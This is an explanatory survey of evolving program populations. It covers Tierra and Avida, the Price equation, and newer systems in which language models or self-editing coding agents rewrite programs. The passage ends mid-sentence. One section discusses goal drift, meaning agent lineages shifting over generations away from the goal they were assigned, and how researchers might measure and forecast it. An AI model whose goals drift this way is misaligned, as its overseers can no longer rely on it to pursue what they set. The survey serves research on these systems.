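# How directed self-modification changes the evolution of software agent populations

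## What makes a population of programs evolve

Digital evolution is the study of populations of computer programs that change over generations through copying, variation and selection. Researchers have run such populations since about 1990. In the best-known early systems, Tierra and Avida, all new variation came from random errors. In newer systems, a program may pass on something it learned while running, a large language model may read a program and write an edited version, or a software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps) may rewrite its own code. These changes favor some outcomes over others, which raises the questions of whether the populations adapt faster, whether their members grow more alike, and whether shifts in what the programs pursue become easier to predict.

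### Copying, variation and selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions for evolution: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The resemblance doesn't have to come from genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would do. Selection doesn't require scarcity either, since it occurs between two strains of bacteria in surplus broth if one divides faster. Programs meet the conditions whenever something copies them, the copies differ, and the differences affect how many further copies each one leaves.

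A program's code is its genotype, and the behaviour it produces is its phenotype. Many genotypes can share a phenotype. In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (2017), Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues studied Avida programs of 100 instructions, each drawn from 26 kinds, which allows about 3 × 10^141 genotypes. These genotypes fall into 512 phenotypes when sorted by which of nine logic operations they perform, and two programs can differ at all 100 positions and still perform the same operations.

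The genotype can also be ordinary text. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. The agents all ran the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, with a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt. An agent's prompt is its genotype, and its phenotype includes how often it is right and how much text it produces. A founding agent and all its descendants form a lineage.

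Fitness is the expected number of offspring. In engineered systems, the word often means the score the system uses to choose which programs to keep and copy, but a higher score doesn't always mean more expected offspring. For example, if the designers wanted a broader search, a high-scoring program that already has many children may get fewer chances to reproduce.

### Where the changes come from

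A variation operator is anything that produces a changed copy of a program. These operators differ in what makes the change and in whether the change depends on experience, meaning what happened when the parent program ran.

| What makes the change | Without experience | With experience |
|---|---|---|
| A random process | A copying error swaps one instruction for another | The error rate rises after a failure |
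| The program itself | A program alters its offspring by a fixed rule | An agent studies its failed tasks, then edits its own code |
| An outside model | A language model rewrites a prompt without seeing any results | A language model reads a program's scores and error messages, then edits it |

Random mutation changes a program without regard to whether the change will help. Directed variation is change that learning, a model or a design process has biased toward some outcomes. The bias need not favor higher fitness. A language model that keeps making programs longer produces directed variation even if the longer programs do worse. A model-proposed edit is one that a language model writes after reading the program. Self-modification is an edit that a program makes to its own code or to the code its descendants will run.

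Experience can enter evolution through Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they learned or acquired during their lives. In *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Koonin and Wolf (2009) count a heritable change as Lamarckian only if the environment causes it, it affects the relevant genes, and it adapts the organism to the same factor that caused it. In Darwinian evolution, the environment only selects among changes that arose anyway. Some cases fall in between. For instance, cells under stress may mutate faster, while the mutations themselves stay random.

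Software also has in-between cases, because an editor can receive a report of a failure and then make an edit that has little to do with it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) looked for this in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents edit their own code. The system usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random as the starting point for an edit. If that failure shapes the edit, the child should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, so it probably would have detected a large effect. An edit that fixed every failure equally would also show no advantage, so the feedback may still have been useful. Another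 of the paper's experiments did show an advantage. After a small language model revised its own instructions in response to a failed question and the correct answer, the revised version solved that question 52% of the time, against 27% for the other failures. Whether an operator uses experience therefore has to be tested, because it can't be determined from a diagram of the system.

### Outside editors and self-editing agents

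In most systems that use language models to evolve programs, the model edits the programs but does not itself evolve. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "evolutionary coding agent" as a task with an automatic evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write the changes, and a search procedure that picks which programs feed the next round. The word "agent" is a little misleading because it covers the whole system, while usually only the programs in the archive evolve. The system usually does not copy the language model or subject it to selection. The prompt changes during the search because it contains earlier programs and their results, but the model stays the same, so a program's success does not improve the model that edits its descendants.

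This holds even when the evolving programs are themselves agents. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, an earlier method, a fixed "meta-agent" designs all the other agents.

Self-editing systems differ because their offspring inherit the ability to edit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that change their own tools and workflows, with an archive that admits only children that can still edit a codebase. Selection therefore acts on the variation operator as well as on the task score. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists related systems, including Gödel Agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while working on a task.

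Agents differ in how much of themselves they can modify. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the underlying language model is frozen, and agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to He, a separate reasoning model also reads the failure log and writes the proposal, which the agent then carries out. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) distinguishes systems that use a language model only as a mutation operator from later ones, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the modification procedure can itself be modified.

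### The Price equation

One piece of bookkeeping covers all of these operators. George Price worked it out around 1970, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives it for discrete generations. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\bar z_{t+1} - \bar z_t = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_i x_i \frac{f_i}{\bar f}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

- $i$ labels a type of program, and $x_i$ is its share of the population in generation $t$.
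- $z_i$ is the value of some trait in type $i$: its length, its speed, its accuracy, anything with a number.
- $\bar z_t = \sum_i x_i z_i$ is the population's mean trait in generation $t$, and $\bar z_{t+1}$ is the mean one generation later.
- $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$, and $\bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i$ is mean fitness.
- $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the offspring of type $i$.
- $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance across the population, with the shares $x_i$ as weights.

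The derivation starts with selection, which by itself changes the share of type $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i f_i/\bar f$. The next generation's mean is therefore the sum of $(x_i f_i/\bar f)\,z_i'$ over all types. Subtracting the old mean, then adding and subtracting the sum of $(x_i f_i/\bar f)\,z_i$, gives the two terms.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when programs with more of the trait leave more offspring. The sum is the transmission term, the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It includes the average effect of any variation operator on the trait, whether the operator is a random swap or a language model. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using the equation to separate the effect of selection on a search from the effects of mutation and crossover (the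 mixing of two parents).

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its mean. If copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero and

$$\bar f_{t+1} - \bar f_t = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \ge 0.$$

This is a discrete-time form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness cannot fall without mutation. Mutation removes that guarantee. Harris notes that most mutations in living things are harmful, so selection raises mean fitness while mutation lowers it.

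If a population is split equally between programs with fitness 1 and programs with fitness 3, its mean fitness is 2 and its variance is 1. The selection term is the variance divided by the mean, or 1/2, so selection alone raises mean fitness from 2 to 2.5. Counting copies gives the same result. If there are 100 programs of each type, they leave 100 and 300 copies, so three-quarters of the new population has fitness 3 and the mean is 2.5.

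Copying can also alter the programs. If random errors, mostly harmful, leave the average child 0.3 less fit than its parent, the new mean is 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2. If helpful edits make the average child 0.3 fitter, the new mean is 2.8. Both changes of 0.3 are invented for illustration. Selection is identical in the two populations, but mean fitness rises by 0.8 in a generation with helpful edits, four times the 0.2 rise with random errors. If the errors lowered the average child's fitness by 0.5, they would cancel the gain from selection entirely.

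The Price equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and some critics have called it empty for that reason. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that it is meant to define selection and transmission in full generality, and that predicting what a population will do takes a more detailed model. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, discusses a related criticism, that the equation in its most abstract form contains too little information to follow a population through several rounds.

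In the example, after one round of perfect copying, the shares are 1/4 and 3/4, the variance has dropped to 0.75, and the next selection term is only 0.3. If the operator had instead moved each child's fitness up or down by 1 with equal probability, the transmission term would again be zero and the mean again 2.5, but the variance would be 1.75 and the next selection term 0.7. So an operator's effect on adaptation depends on the spread of fitness it produces as well as on its average effect. An operator that makes reliably good but similar edits may leave less variation for later selection.

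### Measuring speed, diversity and goal drift

Speed is the gain in fitness per generation, or per unit of compute, since a call to a language model uses far more compute than a random swap. A fair test starts two populations from the same programs, gives them the same selection rule and budget, and changes only the variation operator. The best score at the end of a single run is weak evidence because, as Pelleriti and colleagues point out, it can reflect new algorithmic structure, retuned constants or overfitting to the evaluator.

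Comparing children with their parents gives a closer estimate of the operator's own contribution. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, He found that the average working child scored 1.1 percentage points above its parent when Darwin Gödel Machine agents edited themselves, and 0.7 points below when the initial agent edited every descendant. Averaging over children weights each parent by its number of offspring, so these figures roughly estimate the transmission term for children that worked. They come from 39 and 24 edits, respectively, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the standard errors are above one point and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Scores were still heritable, with a one-point difference between parents corresponding to a difference of about 0.65 points between their children.

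Diversity needs two measures because many genotypes can share a phenotype. Structural diversity is the number and spread of different program forms, ignoring small substitutions within a form. Behavioural diversity is how much the programs differ in what they do when run. Selection narrows a population whichever operator is used, so *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) argues for studying the operator without selection. This means applying it repeatedly and checking whether the programs keep spreading out or return to a small set of favoured forms, called an attractor.

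A run without selection also gives a baseline for how many lineages survive. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition that replaced two random agents each round. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages were left, so chance alone had eliminated two-thirds of them. In a market that charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, only 1.3 lineages survived on average. Turnover was about the same, so selection caused most of the extra loss.

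Goal drift is change over generations in what a lineage's programs pursue, as distinct from how well they score. It differs from neutral drift, which is change in a trait that selection does not act on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for goal drift in current testing, and describes the proposed indices for measuring it as early and non-standardized. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses one approach, which is to assign agents a goal, such as making a profit in simulated stock trading, and score how far their actions depart from it over the last ten steps. This measures drift in one agent during one run. To measure drift across a lineage, researchers would have to give the same test to ancestors and descendants, and the test would have to be separate from the score that determines which programs reproduce.

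To show that the drift is predictable, researchers would also need to forecast its direction and size in advance and check the forecast against fresh runs. The Price equation suggests basing the forecast on how the trait covaries with fitness and which way the operator pushes it. Pilgrim and colleagues come close to measuring both. In their token-charging market nothing penalised wrong answers, yet accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that led to less working-out also led to more mistakes. Without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant over ten runs but hints that the operator was pushing accuracy up. The direction under selection was repeatable: every token-market run ended less accurate than every run in a market that fined wrong answers. A fall in accuracy is a change in behaviour, but not necessarily in goals. Accuracy could fall because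 the prompts came to demand brevity, or because they stopped asking for correct answers, and only the second looks much like a change in what the agents pursue.

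## Random mutation in Tierra and Avida

In Tierra and Avida, programs copy themselves inside a simulated computer. These systems show what selection can achieve with random errors alone. Most of the errors are harmful or have no effect, but a few help a program make more copies of itself.

### How Tierra works

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space. In most earlier simulations of evolution, the simulator did the copying and selected the survivors by rules its designer had written. Ray thought this limited what could evolve. Tierra's programs copy themselves, and no score determines which survive.

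Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks it. Ray designed a language that tolerates mutation better, with only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Some versions of the language used in the programming game Core War have just ten basic commands, but the numbers attached to them bring the total to about 10^11 distinct instructions.

Ray also replaced numbered addresses with templates. In most machine code, a jump specifies an exact memory location, so it can land on the wrong instruction if the code shifts by one place. In Tierra, each jump is followed by a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written 0 and 1. The system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. A jump followed by 0001, for example, lands at the nearest 1110.

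A run goes as follows:

1. Ray places one program, the ancestor, in a block of memory called the soup, which has room for about 60,000 instructions.
2. The program uses templates to find its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a free block of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which gets its own processor.
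3. The system gives each program a short slice of processor time in turn.
4. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the one at the top. Programs move up the queue when they generate errors, so faulty programs tend to die young. The others usually reach the top with age.
5. Throughout the run, the system flips random bits, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for instance by adding two instead of one.

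In Tierra, only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any other program can read or run the code there. Much of what evolved depended on this.

### What evolved in Tierra

The ancestor in Tierra was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how flipping a single bit could turn it into the parent of a parasite. The flip changes the template 1100, which marks the start of the copying code, into 1110, which marks the end of the program. The altered program therefore measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying code. When one of them calls for that code, the template search can find a neighbour's copy, which the parasite then runs.

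The parasites did not damage their hosts directly, but they were shorter and so copied themselves faster. When they became too common, many had no host within reach. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. Other forms followed over about a billion executed instructions:

| Length in instructions | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor, which copied itself unaided |
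| 45 | A parasite that ran its neighbours' copying code |
| 79 | A host that resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | A parasite that could persist alongside the resistant host |
| 80 | A "hyper-parasite", 19 instructions different from the ancestor, that took over parasites' processors |
| 61 | A program that could copy itself only next to similar programs |
| 27 | A cheat that intercepted the jumps passing between those neighbours |

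When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, that code never returned control to the parasite. It put the hyper-parasite's location and length in the parasite's registers, and from then on the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite.

Ray could also change what selection favoured by changing the time slices. Slices of equal size favour short programs, which need less time to copy. Under this setting, the shortest replicator Ray found had 22 instructions. It copied itself in 146 processor cycles, while the ancestor needed 839, so it was 5.75 times as efficient. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray ran them much longer. They had apparently reached local optima, where small changes only made the programs worse.

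One program found after 15 billion instructions used loop unrolling, a technique human programmers also use. The ancestor's copying loop copied one instruction per pass and then checked whether it had finished. The evolved program copied three instructions before each check, so copying each instruction took six cycles instead of ten. Its genome was 36 instructions long, less than half the ancestor's length.

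When Ray made each program's slice of processor time proportional to its length, so that selection favoured neither long nor short programs, program lengths in the populations stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then shifted to about 400 to 800 instructions within one or two million executed instructions.

### Why critics said that novelty ran out

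The physicist Russell Standish wrote that Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), he tested this in Tierra by measuring how much of each program's code affected its behaviour. An instruction counts fully if any change to it alters the program's behaviour, and carries no information if it can mutate freely without doing so. Since Tierra's programs interact, Standish defined behaviour by running them against each other in pairs, and sorted the programs from one long run into 26 types.

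The run lasted six billion instructions. Program length grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526 in the first 1.4 billion of the run, but complexity didn't rise. The ancestor, which Ray had written by hand, scored the highest of the 26 types, with about 70 instructions' worth of information. The last type to appear was 38 instructions long and scored about 26 instructions' worth.

Tierra kept producing new code. Ray counted 366 different program lengths in a run of 526 million instructions, and 1,180 in a run of 2.56 billion. But new kinds of behaviour stopped appearing. The usual explanation, which Standish repeats, is that programs soon exhaust what Tierra's simple environment offers. Once a program copies itself efficiently, it can gain little more except by exploiting other programs or avoiding exploitation.

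Standish acknowledged that a run of six billion instructions might be too short. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* describes a later experiment that also found no open-ended growth. The paper suggests that such growth may be found in the whole ecosystem, since complexity can accumulate in the relations among programs while each program stays simple. There was no good measure of ecosystem complexity to test this idea.

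### How Avida works

Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993 as a successor to Tierra. Each program has private memory and its own processor, and normally cannot run another program's code. The programs occupy the cells of a grid whose edges wrap around. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes a version in which a new program replaces the oldest one in its parent's immediate neighbourhood, so a successful type has to spread cell by cell.

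The other main difference is that Avida programs can earn extra processor time by solving rewarded tasks. A program reads numbers from its environment, processes them and writes out a result. If the result is correct, the program runs faster from then on, and so copies itself sooner. The average time slice stays constant, so as more programs earn the bonus, those without it get less processor time.

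Complexity did increase when programs had tasks to learn. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, tracked programs of 100 instructions and found that the number of instructions carrying information rose over time, apart from brief overshoots after each major innovation. They argue that this must happen in a large asexual population with a fixed genome length and environment, because selection removes mutations that lower fitness by destroying useful information and spreads those that add it.

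This argument concerns information about a particular environment, so the growth can continue only while that environment has more to reward. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* raises the related criticism that Avida's evolution avoids stagnation only because the experimenters supply tasks. In that respect Avida is closer than Tierra to engineered systems, where people define the score. Its variation is as random as Tierra's, but its designers have more influence over the direction of selection.

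### The evolution of a complex function

The best-known Avida experiment tested whether random mutation could produce a function that needs many instructions working together. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions handled copying, and the other 35 were filler. The programs could not perform any logic function.

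The researchers rewarded nine functions that compare strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two input strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The language's only built-in logic instruction is "nand", and EQU requires using it at least five times, more than any other function does. The simplest functions doubled a program's rate of energy intake, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million (2^25) times as much energy as an equally long program that performed none. Programs also received energy in proportion to their length, which removed much of the advantage of being short.

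Copying errors were the only source of new code. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, with all replacements equally likely, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Occasional uneven divisions also duplicated or deleted longer stretches.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It first appeared after between 51 and 721 mutational steps, although 16 well-chosen mutations could have produced it from the ancestor. In one population studied in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Yet the program differed from its parent by a single mutation. The parent already had nearly all the instructions EQU required and used many of them for simpler functions.

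To test whether those simpler functions mattered, the researchers ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. EQU evolved in none of them. These populations produced more genotypes than the earlier ones, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their programs stayed smaller and reproduced faster. But selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. No single simpler function was essential. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two simpler functions at a time, in 36 different combinations, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under every combination.

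Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewarding the intermediate steps had biased the experiment toward success. They replied that, under evolutionary theory, complex features need useful intermediates. The reply is fair as biology, but the result also shows how much the rewards contributed. Random mutation produced EQU in nearly half the runs with a graded series of rewards, and in none of the runs without one.

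Harmful mutations also contributed to the evolution of EQU. In the population studied in detail, the lineage leading to EQU took 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. The second-to-last step disabled NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried this genotype. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the new program, EQU disappeared, which showed that the mutation was necessary in that genome.

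In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a harmful mutation came immediately before it, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation. Most populations therefore didn't need a harmful mutation just before EQU, but the researchers did not run the same test on earlier mutations. An operator that proposed only immediate improvements would have blocked those three routes. It might have found others, since the populations reached EQU in many different ways.

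### How much mutation is best

Useful changes take a long time to appear if mutation is too rare, but programs cannot pass on their existing code intact if it is too common. Adami and Brown measured the range between these extremes by rewarding programs for adding two whole numbers, with smaller rewards for the intermediate steps of reading and writing numbers. They varied the mutation rate from 0.1 to 20 per thousand executed instructions, with up to 20 runs at each rate, and recorded the share of populations that had learned to add by a deadline.

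The share of populations that succeeded rose with the mutation rate, levelled off, and dropped sharply at high rates. Populations of 1,600 programs started to succeed at lower mutation rates than populations of 400, since a larger population produces more mutants at any given rate. The upper limit on the mutation rate was about the same for both, because it depends on whether an individual program can copy itself intact, which population size doesn't affect.

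If a genome picks up $U$ mutations per copy on average, the chance of a perfect copy is roughly $e^{-U}$, which drops steeply as $U$ rises. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, $U$ was 0.225 for the ancestor, so about four copies in five were perfect. With ten times as much mutation, about one in ten would be. Beyond some point, programs no longer leave enough working copies to replace themselves, and the information in the genome is lost. Biologists call this limit the error catastrophe.

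Since $U$ is roughly the error rate per instruction multiplied by the number of instructions, a lineage can also escape by getting shorter. Adami and Brown saw strong pressure to shrink at around ten mutations per thousand executed instructions. In some runs near the limit, programs shortened first and then evolved the ability to add. At somewhat lower rates, the pressure to shrink was weaker but mutation was still too frequent for the adding code to evolve, which left gaps in the range of mutation rates at which populations evolved addition.

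Tierra had a similar limit on mutation. Ray found that mutating about one individual in four per generation shortened programs fastest without risking the population's death. When mutation hit half or all of the individuals, populations often died out. Two other populations died after their programs had grown roughly tenfold at an unchanged mutation rate, as expected, since longer programs collect more mutations at the same rate.

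The best rate also depends on how long the population has to evolve. Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, ran Avida for 200,000 generations at six rates, from 0.25% to 10% per copied instruction. Fitness was highest at the lowest rate and was still rising there when the runs ended. Programs at that rate grew longer and acquired more functions, and 87% of new functions followed an insertion within the previous 20 ancestors. The extra code apparently provided material for later mutations to change. When the researchers switched populations from the lowest rate to the highest halfway through, the genomes shrank, and the reverse switch made them grow. These results are consistent with the earlier optimum, because the lowest rate was the one Lenski and colleagues had used and was probably still high enough to give a population sufficient variation.

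### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, the program that copies itself fastest can lose. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved each of 40 Avida ancestors twice, once at a low mutation rate and once at four times that rate. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won when the rate was low, but in every pair the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

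The slower programs won because mutations did less damage to their offspring. Biologists often picture genotypes as positions on a landscape whose height is fitness. A fast but fragile program occupies a tall, narrow peak, so most mutations greatly reduce its offspring's fitness. A robust program occupies a lower but flatter peak, where its mutated offspring keep most of their fitness.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the trade-off between copying speed and robustness to mutation with two strains in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. Strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive (the 50% without a mutation and a tenth of the rest), as do 60% of B's, and A wins because it copies itself faster.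 If every offspring carries a mutation, only 10% of A's survive, compared with 20% of B's, and B wins despite its slower copying.

More generally, a strain grows at the rate $\sigma Q$, where $\sigma$ is its copying speed and $Q$ is the fraction of its offspring that work. Wilke and Adami take $Q = e^{-\alpha\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $\alpha$ measures how fragile the strain is. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the mutation rate at which the advantage changes hands:

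$$\mu^* = \frac{\ln(\sigma_A/\sigma_B)}{\alpha_A - \alpha_B}$$

If A is 10% faster than B but twice as fragile ($\alpha_A = 0.4$, $\alpha_B = 0.2$), B wins whenever the mutation rate $\mu$ exceeds about 0.48. Harris obtains the same effect for smooth fitness peaks, because mutation spreads offspring around the optimum and fewer of them stay on a narrow peak.

In Price equation terms, the fragile strain gains more from selection and loses more in transmission. In two of the 12 pairs, the losing program copied itself more than ten times as fast as the winner when there were no mutations. A robust mutant can invade even when it starts as a single slow program. Wilke and Adami report that its chance of taking over depends mainly on how well its mutated descendants do, and hardly at all on its own speed.

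The variation operator therefore partly determines which programs are fit. A high rate of random mutation favors code that tolerates random damage. How programs achieve that tolerance is less clear. Avida programs still became more robust when their length was fixed, usually by giving up some speed. Wilke and Adami suggest that redundancy and the loss of finely tuned functions may both contribute.

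### Coevolving parasites

Later versions of Avida brought parasites back in a controlled form. An Avida parasite runs alongside its host's program and usually takes 80% of the host's processor time. It can infect a host only if both perform the same logic task, so the tasks that earn a host energy also determine which parasites can attack it.

In 2014, Luis Zaman and colleagues found that populations evolved more complex functions with such parasites than without them. Gupta and colleagues cite the work as evidence that coevolution promotes both complexity and the capacity to evolve further. The infection rule may explain the result, because a host can escape its current parasites by dropping the tasks they perform and taking up others. Parasites soon evolve to perform the easy tasks, so escape increasingly requires harder ones. When parasites evolve to perform those too, hosts are again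 under pressure to switch, so selection keeps changing even though the experimenters don't change the rewards.

Parasites had also preserved variety in Tierra, though the evidence is a single comparison. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths into one soup with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own.

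Tierra's parasites did not produce the lasting growth in complexity that Standish looked for. A Tierra host could become resistant with a small change to its code, and resistance did not depend on performing harder computations. Avida's infection rule links the two, which may be why parasites had a different effect there.

### Speed, waste and the spread of forms

Random mutation adds little computation to copying a program, because no part of the system has to analyze the code. In 1991, Ray's laptop executed about 12 million Tierra instructions an hour, and larger machines executed about a million a minute. At the faster rate, programs could shrink to between 22 and 30 instructions within five hours, or 300 million executed instructions. By 2000, an Avida generation of several thousand programs took a few seconds, compared with hours for a generation of bacteria.

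Adami and Brown found that more than 90% of those mutations left a program unable to survive. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, one copy in five carried a mutation. Together, these figures would mean that mutation kills about 18% of offspring. This is only a rough estimate because the two experiments used different versions of Avida, but it indicates how large a loss selection may have to make up in each generation before mean fitness can rise. The search also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. A population that tried 12 million genotypes had sampled about one in 5 × 10^63 of those with 50 instructions. It could find EQU only because selection kept the search close to programs that already worked.

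Random mutation produced varied programs. Over several days, Tierra accumulated more than 29,000 self-replicating genotypes of over 300 lengths. In Avida, the first programs to perform EQU in the 23 successful populations were 49 to 356 instructions long, of which 17 to 43 were needed for the function. The mutation process favoured no particular solution, so separate populations were unlikely to converge on the same code.

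Within a population, selection and geography determine how much of this variety lasts. Adami and Brown found that long-lived genotypes were rarer in Tierra than in Avida. For each tenfold increase in age, the number of genotypes fell by a factor of about 40 in Tierra and about 14 in Avida, up to a cutoff at very old ages. They attribute the difference to Tierra's single reaper queue, through which a successful program anywhere in the soup can displace programs everywhere else. The two systems recorded short-lived genotypes differently, so the comparison isn't exact. The mutation rate also affected variety in Tierra. Programs became efficient fastest when mutation hit one individual in four per generation, but the most program lengths coexisted, and for the longest time, when it hit one in eight or one in sixteen.

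## Programs that control how they are copied

In most of the Tierra and Avida experiments described above, the simulator introduced copying errors at a rate the researchers set. But a program's own code can determine how its offspring differ from it, even when no part of the system understands the code. Selection then acts on the amount and kind of variation as well as on the programs' other traits. It often favours programs whose offspring vary less, and a lineage that copies itself perfectly may stop evolving.

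### Avida programs that miscopy themselves

Most Avida experiments start from a hand-written ancestor that copies itself exactly unless the simulator introduces an error. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, instead searched for replicators among three billion random programs, a billion each of 8, 15 and 30 instructions. They found 170 whose offspring could also reproduce. When they switched off the simulator's mutations, the six replicators with 8 instructions copied themselves exactly, but none of the longer ones did.

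Those errors came from the programs' own code. An Avida program copies itself in a loop, with a read-head marking the instruction to copy and a write-head marking its place in the offspring's blank memory. If the heads are misaligned, instructions land in the wrong places, and the offspring may begin with one or two blanks. These errors are a form of undirected self-modification, and the same program makes the same error every time.

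LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, repeated the analysis for programs of 15 instructions, this time also fixing the offspring's length at 15. Of 75 replicators, 22 copied themselves exactly and 53 did not. The paper calls the 53 "proto-replicators" because their descendants eventually copied themselves exactly, which means the self-caused variation was temporary.

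About 97% of the 170 replicators in the 2015 experiments at least doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations. All 58 replicators with 15 instructions evolved a new logic function in at least one of ten populations. The hand-written ancestor did worst on this test, evolving new functions in only one population of ten.

The 2016 experiments suggest that the design of the copying code mattered more than the miscopying. Nearly all the replicators separated their read-heads and write-heads in one of two ways. Some moved the write-head 15 places in a single jump. Others moved both heads forward together by running their copying loop about 15 times, then sent the read-head back to the start.

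| How the program separates its heads | Programs | Copied themselves exactly | Evolved new functions in all ten populations | Never evolved a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 62 | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| Step by step | 12 | 11 | 7 | 2 |

The jumping programs evolved to reproduce faster than the stepping programs. If the copying loop has $L$ instructions, of which $V$ are copy instructions, the fastest jumping programs need $15 - L + 15L/V$ steps to reproduce, and stepping programs need $15L$ more. If one of three instructions in the loop is a copy instruction, jumping programs need 57 steps and stepping programs need 102. But mutations that speed up copying use up positions in the genome where new functions could have arisen. When LaBar and colleagues selected for speed alone before rewarding logic functions, the number of jumping programs that evolved any function fell from 26 to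 7, while the stepping programs did about as well as before. Since most jumping programs also miscopied themselves, these experiments can't isolate the effect of miscopying.

The advantage in speed also depended on the setting. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, which fell into the same two classes. Genomes could grow in these experiments, and the stepping programs grew longer, gained more fitness than the jumping programs, and were the only ones to evolve new functions.

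### Programs that build their own offspring

In autoconstructive evolution, each program contains an attempt at solving a problem and instructions for making its offspring. Lee Spector designed the programming language Push partly for this purpose. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, including code, which lets a program manipulate code as easily as numbers. An instruction that lacks the inputs it needs does nothing, so randomly altered programs still run.

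An early system of this kind, Pushpop, solved only simple problems, such as finding the formula $y = 5x^2 + x - 2$ from examples. Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, describe a stronger successor called AutoDoG, which produces each child as follows:

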